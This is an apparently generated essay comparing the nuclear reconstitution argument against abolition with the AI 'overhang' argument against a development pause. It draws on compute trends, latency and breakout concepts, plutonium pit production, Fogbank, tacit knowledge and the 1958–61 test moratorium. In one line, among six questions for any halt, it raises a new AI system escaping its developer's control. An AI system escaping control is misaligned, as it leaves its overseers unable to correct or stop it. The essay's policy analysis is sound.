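# Nuclear Reconstitution and AI Overhang: Where the Analogy Breaks Down

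## The two arguments and the terms they use

Nuclear reconstitution is the rebuilding of nuclear weapons after a state has dismantled them. An AI overhang is a stock of computer chips and known methods that developers could quickly turn into stronger AI systems but have not. Both ideas support the objection that stopping a dangerous product leaves much of the means of making it in place. Critics of nuclear abolition argue that disarmed states could race to rebuild their weapons, making a world without them less stable than one in which existing arsenals deter attack. Critics of a pause in AI development argue that chips and methods would accumulate during the pause, and that capabilities would jump when it ended.

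### What a weapon and a model require

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. Carlson, in *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, written around 2015 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that no technical barrier stops an enrichment plant built to make reactor fuel from making bomb-grade uranium. The plutonium in an ordinary power reactor's spent fuel, however, is only around 55 percent plutonium-239, and weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93 percent. The state must then shape the metal into a core and build a weapon design around it, with explosive charges to compress the core, fast electrical components and a neutron source. It also needs a way to deliver the weapon. A truck or a fishing boat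 could carry a bomb, but Carlson thinks a credible deterrent needs a delivery system likely to get through, which in practice means ballistic missiles.

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, requires chips, algorithms, data and a training run. The chips are specialised processors in data centres that supply computing capacity, or compute. The algorithms determine how the model is built and how it learns. In the training run, thousands of chips work through the data for weeks or months and adjust billions of internal numbers. The result is a file, which its owner can copy at almost no cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in compute for notable training runs at about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute, and multiplying raw compute by this gain in efficiency gives "effective" compute.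 Between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, raw compute rose roughly 10,000-fold, and four years of better methods, at an estimated threefold gain a year, multiplied effective compute by about another 80. The effect of algorithms can be visible in a single pair of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that GPT-5 came out about a month after rival xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute.

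Algorithms also depend on chips, since researchers test ideas by running experiments, but how closely is unsettled. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models better methods as resulting from experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task an AI can complete. The paper calls that assumption contestable. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what share of a catalogue of past innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though caps ten to a hundred times below the compute used for the frontier models of 2025 might. A ban that covers only large training runs still allows small experiments, so on either paper's account some research would continue.

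### The arguments, premise by premise

The economist Thomas Schelling, who had written on deterrence and disarmament since the early 1960s, gave the case against zero a compact form. The reconstitution argument of Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, comes down to four premises:

1. Former nuclear states keep the means to rebuild: trained people, laboratories, plants and perhaps hidden fissile material.
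2. They could turn those means into weapons fast, in weeks or months.
3. In a war or a serious crisis, each government would expect the others to rebuild and would start rebuilding itself.
4. The first to finish a few weapons could coerce its rivals, or destroy their facilities before they caught up.

Conclusion: a world without nuclear weapons would be less stable than one with some.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose, makes the overhang argument against a pause that stops software and exempts hardware. Other critics add algorithms to the pile, and the full version runs:

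1. A pause leaves developers the means to train stronger models, and the means grow, because chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. Developers could turn those means into much stronger models fast, and so make up most of the lost progress.
3. The pause ends suddenly.
4. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years.

Conclusion: AI development after a pause would be more dangerous than steady development without one.

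Premises 1 and 2 match well, except for the growth. Premise 3 matches less well, because Schelling gives a specific cause, mutual fear in a crisis, while the overhang argument requires only that the halt end abruptly, for any reason.

The two arguments differ at premise 4. In the nuclear case, the danger is that someone else rebuilds weapons first, whereas in the AI case it is the speed of progress, which could endanger even a single developer with no rivals. Belrose argues that when progress is gradual, each system is only modestly stronger than the last, so developers can find and correct faults and use tested models to help check the next one. A sudden jump in capability would remove that opportunity. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that society would also have less time to get used to each level before the next arrives, but concedes that nobody knows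 whether very rapid growth would follow a pause.

This premise also depends on how danger scales with speed. If developers cross the same stretch of capability in half the time, at twice the danger per month, the total danger is unchanged. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) therefore bases the overhang worry on the possibility that danger rises more than proportionally with speed. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption, and the reconstitution argument doesn't need a similar one.

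The two arguments also have different baselines for failure. Schelling compares a world with zero nuclear weapons to an armed peace that had already lasted more than six decades. In the overhang argument, the alternative to a jump in AI capabilities is continued development towards systems that nobody has yet built.

### Latency, reconstitution and breakout

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, given its materials, plants and know-how. Scholars often reduce this to a technical test. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, and find 32 that have ever had one, besides the ten that went on to obtain weapons. The test is easy to apply but doesn't measure how long a state would need to build a weapon. People sometimes describe Japan as a screwdriver's turn from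 the bomb, which Carlson calls simplistic because it leaves out weapon design and delivery. In 1999, US intelligence estimated that Japan could build a crude device within a year, and other analysts' estimates range from under six months to two years, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

Schelling suggested that the question of whether a country "has" the bomb is better answered with a schedule of how many weapons, of what yield, by what date. The same kind of answer suits AI, where the schedule would list which models a developer could train by what date, given its chips and methods.

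Latency can be a by-product of civil nuclear power. Carlson calls it hedging when a government cultivates latency on purpose, so that it could arm within weeks to a few years. The two differ largely in intent, and the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment programme with no clear civilian purpose.

Reconstitution is the use of latency by a state that once had nuclear weapons to build them again. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) applies the word both to a nuclear power that rebuilds a shrunken arsenal and to the return of weapons in a disarmed world. Only the second matters for the argument above. The ability to rebuild can also be an argument for abolition. The disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell developed the idea of "weaponless deterrence" in the 1980s, which holds that states' shared ability to rebuild could deter cheating.

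Breakout means breaking a limit, openly or in secret, to gain the forbidden capability before others can respond. Breakout time is the time between deciding to do this and having the capability. The response window is the part of that time left for other parties to act once they have detected the breakout. A breakout time of a year gives little protection if nobody notices until the eleventh month. Even prompt detection does not guarantee a timely response, because, as Carlson warns, governments may still be deliberating when the weapon is ready.

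### Two meanings of overhang

An overhang, the AI counterpart of nuclear latency, is a capacity, and nothing happens until somebody uses it. But "overhang" has two meanings, and the older one does not involve pauses.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, replied to forecasters who expected cheap hardware to bring human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg summarised their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. Little will be left for extra copies, and the supply of new hardware will limit any intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep getting cheaper for years while researchers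 look for the missing ideas. When they find them, enough machines will already exist to run many copies, or very fast ones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call this a "computing overhang" and imagine AIs soon outnumbering people.

In the discussion thread *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* objected by asking why developers would not have used hardware already, on the way to human level, if it is cheap and useful. One participant suggested that the right software might fail completely until it suddenly worked, but admitted that this jump would itself need explaining. The record since 2010 favours the objection, since developers have used large amounts of compute for training at every step without waiting for a missing insight.

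In the later meaning of "overhang", a legal restriction explains why useful chips would go unused. *Cruxes for overhang*, written by Zach Stein-Perlman for the forecasting group AI Impacts, uses "overhang" for any situation in which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. Under a legal restriction, the developers know what to do next, but the law forbids it. A hardware overhang, in this sense, is compute that exists but is not being used to build stronger models. An algorithmic overhang consists of known methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale.

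How much of the lost ground developers recover after a pause is a separate question. AI Impacts describes two extremes. In one, capabilities quickly return to the level they would have reached without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays capabilities by two years. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome between the two, partly because developers learn from each training run how to do a bigger one. Catch-up means any faster-than-normal progress back towards the old path, even if developers never fully return to it.

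A pause can create both kinds of overhang at once, since chips that train a model can also run it. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's essay guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 processors to train and about eight to run. On those rough figures, the training cluster could run more than a thousand copies. The extra capacity to run models can also be used during the pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* notes that cheaper hardware lets existing models generate many answers, compare them and check their own work, so they keep getting more capable while training is paused.

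### Three ways a halt can end

In a planned restart, the parties end the halt on a date or condition they agreed on beforehand. Everyone has notice, so the size of the jump matters much more than secrecy. Governments could soften the jump by lifting limits in stages. Belrose doubts that this fully solves the problem, because the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have with no pause. Nuclear abolition has no scheduled restart. The closest equivalent is the emergency "rearmament agreement" that Schelling mentions in passing, under which all sides would build small arsenals subject to inspection.

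An open collapse comes without such notice. In the ending Schelling feared most, one party renounces the halt, or visibly ignores it, and the others rush to follow. AI Impacts lists several possible triggers for such a collapse in AI, including a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success alarms a government into repealing its own limits. A halt could also end abruptly without a race, for example if a court struck down a domestic cap and freed companies at home when no foreign rival had moved.

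In a secret breakout, one party builds while the rest still observe the halt, so breakout time and the response window matter most. How easily an AI breakout could stay hidden depends partly on the scale of training. Stein-Perlman judges it much easier to monitor training runs above 10^26 operations than all those above 10^20, and expects any fixed threshold to become harder to police as the world's compute grows. A secret breakout may also turn into an open race if it is discovered early.

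### Six questions for any halt

Abolition treaties, export controls and training bans differ too much for a single verdict on "the analogy". Six questions make them comparable.

1. What does the halt preserve? A ban on warheads may leave enrichment plants running. A ban on training may leave chip factories, research staff and every existing model.
2. Does it grow, hold or decay? Ford counts the loss of skilled people and the slow atrophy of programmes among the difficulties of staying ready to rebuild. Under a pause that exempts chips and research, the drift is the other way.
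3. How fast can its holders convert it into the dangerous capability? For weapons this is a matter of materials and engineering. For AI it depends on how complete catch-up is, and how long a training run takes.
4. Who holds it? An evenly spread capacity may deter cheating. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, relied on this when it proposed placing nuclear plants in several countries, so that no government would gain by seizing its own.
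5. What does finishing first win? It could be a lasting monopoly, a few months' lead or, if the new system escapes its developer's control, nothing anyone would want.
6. Can others notice and respond in time? They need a warning that arrives early enough, and also something useful to do with it, whether that is sanctions, an attack on the facilities or a matching build-up. In AI a matching build-up means more developers moving at speed, which is the very thing premise 4 of the overhang argument warns against.

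## Rebuilding nuclear weapons after abolition

Schelling worries most about what a major war would do to a disarmed world. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but by 1945 the United States had invented, built and used them. It took about five years to make its first two bombs. After abolition, nobody would have to invent the weapons again, and Schelling guesses that India, having already built them, might rebuild in a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

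He points out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment, and that the water at the bottom of a well would mask its radiation. He therefore doubts that inspectors would find it without a whistle-blower. A responsible government would keep some for emergencies and would have to assume that its rivals had done the same. It would also want a plan for restarting production, staff who rehearsed the plan, and a list of foreign nuclear facilities to attack. With these preparations in place, the mutual rush to rearm could begin as soon as a major war looked likely.

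The first country to rebuild its weapons could bomb its enemy's laboratories and plants while building more, and demand surrender. It could threaten to do this unless the enemy let in teams to find and destroy everything useful for rearmament. Or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders in a single strike. Schelling remarks that all of this would count as self-defence, so governments that fear an aggressor could race to rearm even if none exists.

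A government that rebuilds nuclear weapons first gains very little if its rival finishes a day later, but a lead of six months might decide a war.

### Factory against factory

Jonathan Schell had built a plan for abolition on this point in *The Abolition* (1984), twenty-five years before Schelling's essay. As Ford recounts, Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without world government, and he started from the fact that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb. His treaty would let countries keep considerable preparations for rearmament, in an agreed state of readiness, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." A country that cheated would know that the countries it threatened would build weapons too, and that it could at most bring back the old balance of terror.

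He added the condition that no surprise attack or secret rearmament could be allowed to destroy a country's capacity to rebuild, because that capacity was now its deterrent. He also favoured large, openly deployed defences, which would face only the small, untested force a cheat could build in secret.

The strategist Herman Kahn wrote in 1960 that a standing ability to mobilise could be especially valuable under arms control, and in the 1980s he argued that it could make breakout unprofitable. But he thought that if a total disarmament treaty collapsed and one side found itself well ahead, that side might feel it was doing the world a service by attacking before the balance of terror returned. He also pointed out that ten hidden warheads, which would hardly matter between countries with a thousand each, would give their owner a monopoly if no other country had any.

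Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that only finished weapons deter, not the factories that could make them. Arsenals that could survive an attack had removed the temptation to strike first, and he expected potential arsenals to bring it back, along with a permanent competition over who could rebuild fastest. He also worried about the weeks before a victim had rearmed. An aggressor could seize a city in that time, and the victim would then have bombs it could hardly use to get the city back.

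Ford also reviews the replies. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual" nuclear arsenals, considered it highly unlikely that countries would plan to fire their weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford disagrees because a government that is losing a war and briefly holds the only bombs may not follow its peacetime doctrine. The temptation to use them would go away only if the slower side's capacity to rebuild were invulnerable, and Ford gives good reasons to doubt that it could be. Today an enemy has to find a submarine at sea to stop its missiles, but after abolition it could bomb the hall where workers reassemble the warheads, the missile store, the port, or any other link between them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggest deep tunnels, but parts stored in a tunnel would still have to be made into a working system. Inspection makes the problem worse, because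 an enemy could use a thorough record of what each country has kept to choose targets.

This is probably the most damaging objection to weaponless deterrence, because it removes the condition that Schell himself thought essential. A narrower objection is that a country that wants the bomb because it fears a neighbour's tanks may be content to see everybody rearm.

### What inspectors could see

The race also depends on hidden material, or at least on the fear of it. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough to stay close to a weapon. If he is right, the race would involve only those two countries, rather than the dozen or more on high alert that Schelling imagined.

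Harald Müller, a German political scientist, argues that no government would hide bomb material in a kitchen refrigerator or a well, where somebody might steal it. It would put up fences and post guards, which inspectors can look for. A real ability to rebuild weapons also requires many specialists, who have to practise or risk failing when they are needed. A group of weapons experts rehearsing a treaty violation in suitable buildings would be conspicuous. Müller expects inspectors to have much wider powers than they do today, since states would not have disarmed otherwise.

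The point about rehearsal is stronger than the point about fences. Armies guard many places, so an inspector would learn little from one more locked bunker inside an existing base. A team that stays in practice is harder to disguise. But Schell's treaty would permit such practice, and Ford notes that inspectors would then have to distinguish a routine drill from the start of a breakout. A drill held at a tense time might even set off the race to rearm. Müller's warning signs are therefore clearest under a treaty that bans the preparations weaponless deterrence relies on. This seems consistent with his position, since Ford quotes him calling virtual arsenals a bad idea as a permanent arrangement.

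Müller and Bollfrass object more fundamentally that Schelling removes the weapons but leaves world politics as it was. In their view, governments that thought a major war likely would keep fifty or a few hundred warheads rather than go to zero. Bollfrass adds that governments that did disarm fully must already have stopped believing that a handful of bombs can dominate the world. He argues that small numbers of nuclear weapons can burn cities but are poor at defeating armies, and that the disarmed powers would have agreed on a swift conventional response to any violation.

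This argument is persuasive for the year in which the last warhead is eliminated, but less so for the fortieth year of the treaty, when different governments may be in office and relations may have soured. Detection also helps only if somebody is willing to act on it. The former weapons inspector David Kay, whom Ford cites, notes that Allied inspectors between the wars ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Kay argues that governments find reasons not to confirm a violation because doing so would force them to make unwelcome decisions.

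### What keeps in storage

Schell and Schelling both assume that a government will still be able to rebuild nuclear weapons when it decides to. This is close to true for the fissile metal. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock loses less than 0.2 percent of it in fifty years. Uranium-235 lasts far longer. Radioactive decay also damages the surrounding metal, and this damage limits the life of a finished plutonium core, which weapons engineers call a pit. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2006 that most types of American pit should last at least a century before this ageing mattered.

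Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about a quarter of a stock is left after 25 years. Modern warheads use tritium gas to "boost" their fission stage. As that stage begins to explode, a little fusion in the gas releases neutrons that greatly strengthen the fission. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, explains that a poorly boosted fission stage may fail to ignite the much larger fusion stage, leaving an explosion many times weaker than planned. A country that wanted to restore its old hydrogen bombs after thirty years would therefore need new tritium, with a reactor and an extraction plant to supply it. American planners found after the Cold War that they needed a new source because they had closed the old production reactors.

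The bombs of 1945 did not use boosting, but the device that started the chain reaction needed polonium, half of which decays in under five months.

### Plutonium cores since Rocky Flats

Making a core has turned out to be much harder than keeping one. During the Cold War, the United States could make hundreds of cores a year at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. The plant closed in 1989 because of severe plutonium contamination, before it had finished making cores for the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Cold War was ending, so officials saw no hurry to replace the plant. But after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, they realised that checking the W88 would mean removing cores from the stockpile, and that each would need a replacement.

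Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, took over making the cores. According to Ford, who interviewed its experts, the laboratory had to develop partly new methods of machining, welding and inspection, under safety rules that Rocky Flats had never met. For lack of space it cast its cores, whereas Rocky Flats had wrought them. Cast metal is slightly weaker, which was a concern because the W88's design leaves little room for error and engineers could no longer test one by exploding it. Los Alamos delivered its first core in 2003, and one passed the government's quality review in 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed. "We could do it after ten years," an expert told Ford, "but it was really hard." The same expert wondered whether anybody could do it after twenty years, or fifty.

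A larger effort is now under way to make plutonium cores for a newer warhead, the W87-1. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons plants, accepted the first core on 1 October 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NNSA completes and diamond-stamps first plutonium pit for W87-1 warhead* (2024). The target is at least 80 a year. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* reports that the agency's preferred plan is to make 30 of them at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River in South Carolina.

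Los Alamos has produced far fewer plutonium cores than promised. *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025), a tally by the watchdog Los Alamos Study Group, lists a March 2022 commitment to produce a first core in 2023, ten in 2024 and thirty in 2026. A year later, the date for thirty a year had moved to late 2030, with even odds of reaching that number in any given year. The Washington Times (2025) found only one announced core of stockpile quality in the two years to October 2025. The group's director, Greg Mello, told the newspaper that he expected thirty a year in 2030 or 2031.

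The official account is more optimistic, though hard to check. In January 2026 the laboratory's director said that it had exceeded all its objectives for core production but could not give the number, which is secret (Salem 2026, *Director says LANL exceeds pit production objectives*). In April the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee that production had "just begun". *EnergySec* (Salem 2026) gives the goals as 100 cores during the present administration and 80 a year by 2030. The Savannah River plant will not be ready in time to help meet the second goal. A government audit, cited in the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, puts the plant's cost at more than $22 billion and expects builders to finish it by September 2035. Los Alamos would therefore have to produce all 80 cores a year by 2030, and it has had trouble obtaining even the sealed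 gloveboxes in which workers handle plutonium.

In the spring of 2026, 37 years after Rocky Flats stopped production, the United States was only beginning to make cores in series again. This gap is limited evidence of how long rearmament would take in a race, because the United States had thousands of working warheads throughout and faced no emergency. It also insisted on certifying the cores without a test explosion and on protecting its workers, requirements that a frightened government might drop. But the programme had advantages that a disarmed country would lack, including weapons to take apart and a laboratory that had never stopped working on them.

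A government could also save time by reusing old cores. Mello said that the NNSA might meet its deadlines partly by recertifying them. A government that had hidden a few dozen finished cores before abolition would not need a production line at first, and on JASON's estimate the cores would still be usable two generations later.

Some countries would also start with an advantage. Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States built its own once and then maintained them. James Acton and two co-authors, cited by Ford, infer that Russia can probably make far more cores a year than the United States, a gap they call "strategically problematic" in a race to rebuild.

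### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, an American warhead that entered service in 1978. Journalists have guessed that it is a very light solid that fills space between the fission and fusion stages. In 2000 the NNSA began planning to refurbish the warhead, with work to start in 2007. The agency then discovered that nobody could make Fogbank any more. It had kept few records of the process used in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

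Engineers designed a new process from what they could piece together. The product was not quite right, and by 2007 the programme was in crisis. In 2008, after what Ford describes as almost heroic efforts, they made acceptable Fogbank, at first without knowing what had fixed the problem. Later study found that the old process had let in an impurity that improved the material by slightly changing its structure. The cleaner modern process had removed that impurity, so workers now add a little of it on purpose.

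Better records would have helped only partly, because the original makers did not know that the impurity mattered and so could not have written it down. The loss also went unnoticed until someone needed the material, even though the country had thousands of warheads and a large budget for maintaining them.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that much of bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, the kind a person has of how to ride a bicycle. Explicit knowledge can be put into words, diagrams or equations and survives in libraries, but tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice. If one generation fails to hand it on, the next has to develop it again. A long enough halt in design and production, perhaps two generations, might therefore "uninvent" nuclear weapons,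 in the sense that people could still make them but would have to repeat much of the original work.

Their evidence begins with wartime Los Alamos. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb well, and the physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend that once the plutonium existed the rest would be easy. The first staffing plan for the laboratory listed 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, most of them solving problems that the physicists had not foreseen, such as how to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

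Copying an existing bomb also took years. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full backing but took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had an even better start, because some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote down what they remembered, but it still needed five years. Both countries spent part of that time producing plutonium, so the dates alone do not establish how much of it was due to missing skill.

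The last evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of US weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet considered a prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive yield pretty good. They relied on judgment where the programs fell short. A newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on weapon design but gave up. Estimates of the number of good US designers in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. Ford adds that by the late 1990s about 60 percent of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65 years old.

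As MacKenzie acknowledges, these witnesses had an interest in believing that only experienced people could do their work, because a ban on testing was threatening it. They had also spent their careers on compact, finely tuned warheads, where small errors can ruin the result. Larger and simpler bombs tolerate more error. Until North Korea's weak first test in 2006, the record of first tests also suggested that experience was less necessary than the witnesses claimed. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded at the first attempt, mostly with little or no help from people who had done it before.

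A Livermore experiment supports a similar point about design. According to the science magazine Nautilus, the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons work, gave them only unclassified information, and asked them to design a credible bomb. They produced a design, but they did not have to refine plutonium, cast explosives or build anything, the tasks that had required so many engineers at Los Alamos.

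The sociologists concede three further points. People who rebuild will know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, which the first team did not. They can borrow skills from civil nuclear power and conventional weapons. And there may be simpler routes to a crude bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article of the same year, that people willing to cut corners might put a crude device together reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa to some extent did so. These concessions limit their claim to sophisticated weapons. Fogbank, which came to light a decade later, supports that narrower claim well but has little bearing on crude weapons.

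### How long rebuilding would take

Fissile metal and finished cores last for a century or more, and published physics remains available indefinitely. Tritium decays within decades, and a country can lose its production lines and experienced teams just as quickly. Rebuilding time therefore depends on what a country has kept and what kind of weapon it wants, so a single figure makes little sense.

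- **Hidden cores and a practised team.** Schelling's weeks are plausible here, at least for a few weapons of a simple or well-preserved design. These preparations are also the ones that Müller expects inspectors to notice.
- **Fissile material but no practised team.** Los Alamos went from introductory lectures in April 1943 to a successful test in July 1945, and had to wait for its material as well. A capable country repeating known work should manage a crude bomb in less than those 27 months, though nobody has tried it after a long break.
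- **Neither.** The first programmes, which had to produce their own material, took from three years in the United States to about ten in India. Surviving enrichment or reprocessing plants would shorten this a good deal.
- **A modern thermonuclear arsenal.** This needs tritium, special materials and designers with judgment. The American experience with cores suggests many years at a peacetime pace, and there is no good evidence of how far an emergency would compress them.

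Decay therefore weakens the premise that former nuclear powers could all rearm in weeks or months. The danger remains, however, since a few crude bombs may be enough to coerce a country that has none. Supporters of abolition also have to choose between letting the ability to rebuild decay and maintaining it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge, along with the dismantling of the institutions that carry it, as part of making disarmament last. Schell's scheme requires that ability to be maintained, because it relies on working factories for deterrence.

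If countries let their weapons-building skills lapse, a race to rebuild would take longer and give other governments more time to respond, provided that all countries lost the skills at a similar rate. Ford doubts that they would, because a dictatorship could order its weapons scientists to stay in their jobs, while a market economy would have to persuade talented people to spend their careers not building anything. Mazarr thinks such differences are manageable because a lead of a few hundred weapons would not let either side disarm the other. That may be true late in a race, but at the start, a delay of several months on one side would leave the other with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

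Governments also would not know how quickly they could rebuild. US policy has long required the Nevada test site to be ready to resume testing within two years, but Ford reports that this readiness has been more theoretical than real. A disarmed government could believe for decades that it was six months from a bomb, then find out in a crisis that it was three years away. Its rivals, planning for the worst, would have kept assuming six months.

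## Nuclear limits under which know-how kept growing

American weapons workers lost the skills to make plutonium cores and Fogbank because they stopped making them. Under a narrower limit, experts keep working and can get closer to being able to take the forbidden step without breaking the rules. According to the overhang argument, this would happen during an AI pause, and it has happened at least twice with nuclear weapons. The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 stopped nuclear explosions but not weapons research. The 2015 agreement with Iran also limited research, but after it broke down, Iran gained knowledge that no later agreement could remove.

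### The test moratorium

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union carried out two last tests in early November, and then neither country tested for 34 months. They had signed no agreement, and neither had inspectors in the other's territory. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the formal pledge lapse, promising only to give notice before testing again. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that he would not test unless the West did. France had made no such promise and exploded four bombs in the Sahara. According to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a Soviet negotiator warned in 1961 that more French tests might compel his country to resume.

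The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 stopped only the explosions. Eisenhower said publicly that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. Production also continued, and the American stockpile roughly tripled over those years.

Designers at Los Alamos used the pause in testing to study old test results more closely. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes a June 1959 memorandum warning that several warheads in or near the stockpile might not be "one-point safe". If an accident set off the high explosive at a single point, such a warhead might produce a nuclear explosion. The warning put in doubt four weapon systems, all of which had entered service in 1958, and the designers could not run the tests that were the obvious remedy.

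Eisenhower approved a substitute, and from January 1960 Los Alamos carried out 35 small underground experiments, in which staff detonated a weapon's explosive around too little fissile material for a real nuclear explosion. The largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Officials decided that these were not weapons tests. For one warhead, the experiments pointed to a safer version that the laboratory had, by luck, already tested at full yield before 1958, so the military could modify its stockpile. When a bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and the explosive in one of its bombs went off, there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant yield would have been over a thousand times more likely without the change. For another warhead, the designers could specify a safe version but could not tell how powerful it would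 be, and it had to wait until testing resumed.

### How each side got ready

The Americans kept their designers but let much of their ability to test run down. The Army had 1,000 people at the Pacific proving ground on Eniwetok at the end of 1958 and twenty a year later, by which time the site needed twelve months' notice before a test. At Los Alamos, many of the test staff moved to a nuclear rocket project. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, thought this sensible. He wrote in March 1960 that the laboratory should act as if there would be no tests that year, and guessed that if he was wrong, the real delay might be no more than ten days.

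His colleagues also didn't expect to gain much by resuming tests. In July 1961 Bradbury and Carson Mark, who led the laboratory's theorists, told the White House that new tests might double the yield per pound of the larger weapons and improve the smaller ones somewhat. A scientific panel that met that summer found no urgent technical need to test. It also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had been testing in secret, though it thought secret testing was feasible.

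The Soviet Union was secretly preparing to resume testing openly. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that they would test in the autumn. The first public sign was a broadcast on 28 August telling aircraft to avoid an area of Siberia. Two or three days later Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out the first test on 1 September. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the yield as 16 kilotons.

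John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, counts 45 Soviet shots in 65 days in his foreword to Ogle's history. Fourteen of them exceeded a megaton, nearly doubling the number of megaton-range shots the Soviet Union had fired, which stood at sixteen before the moratorium. Foster puts the largest at 63 megatons, while President Kennedy gave 58 in a televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). Russian records published after the Cold War give 50, and also list more small shots than American monitors counted. Kennedy said that over half of the tests served to develop new weapons, particularly more powerful ones.

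Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first, of under three kilotons, took place in Nevada ten days later. The underground series, Nougat, had 44 shots by mid-1962, none larger than about 70 kilotons. Larger weapons had to be tested in the Pacific, where the first shot took place only in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began. The Pacific series, Operation Dominic, had 36 shots with a combined yield of about 38 megatons, the largest just over eight megatons. Foster called the return to testing "technically agonizing", although Ogle doubted that a fully maintained Eniwetok would have made it happen sooner.

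Kennedy concluded that a free country could not simply hold its laboratories in readiness, because top scientists would not concentrate for years on an experiment that might never happen. Ford has much the same worry about market economies after disarmament.

### Stored-up tests or stored-up progress

The number of tests gives a rough measure of how far each country caught up on testing after the moratorium. Standard tallies list 34 Soviet tests in 1958, none in the next two years, 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. At its 1958 rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out about 140 tests between the start of the moratorium and the end of 1962, and it carried out 138. The United States tested 77 times in 1958. At that rate it would have carried out about 320 tests over the same period, but it carried out 106.

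The baseline is high because both countries had hurried to test before the 1958 deadline. Against the average for 1957 and 1958, the Soviet Union, which chose when to end the halt, exceeded its earlier testing trend by about a third. The United States, which was caught by surprise, still made up less than half of the tests it had missed.

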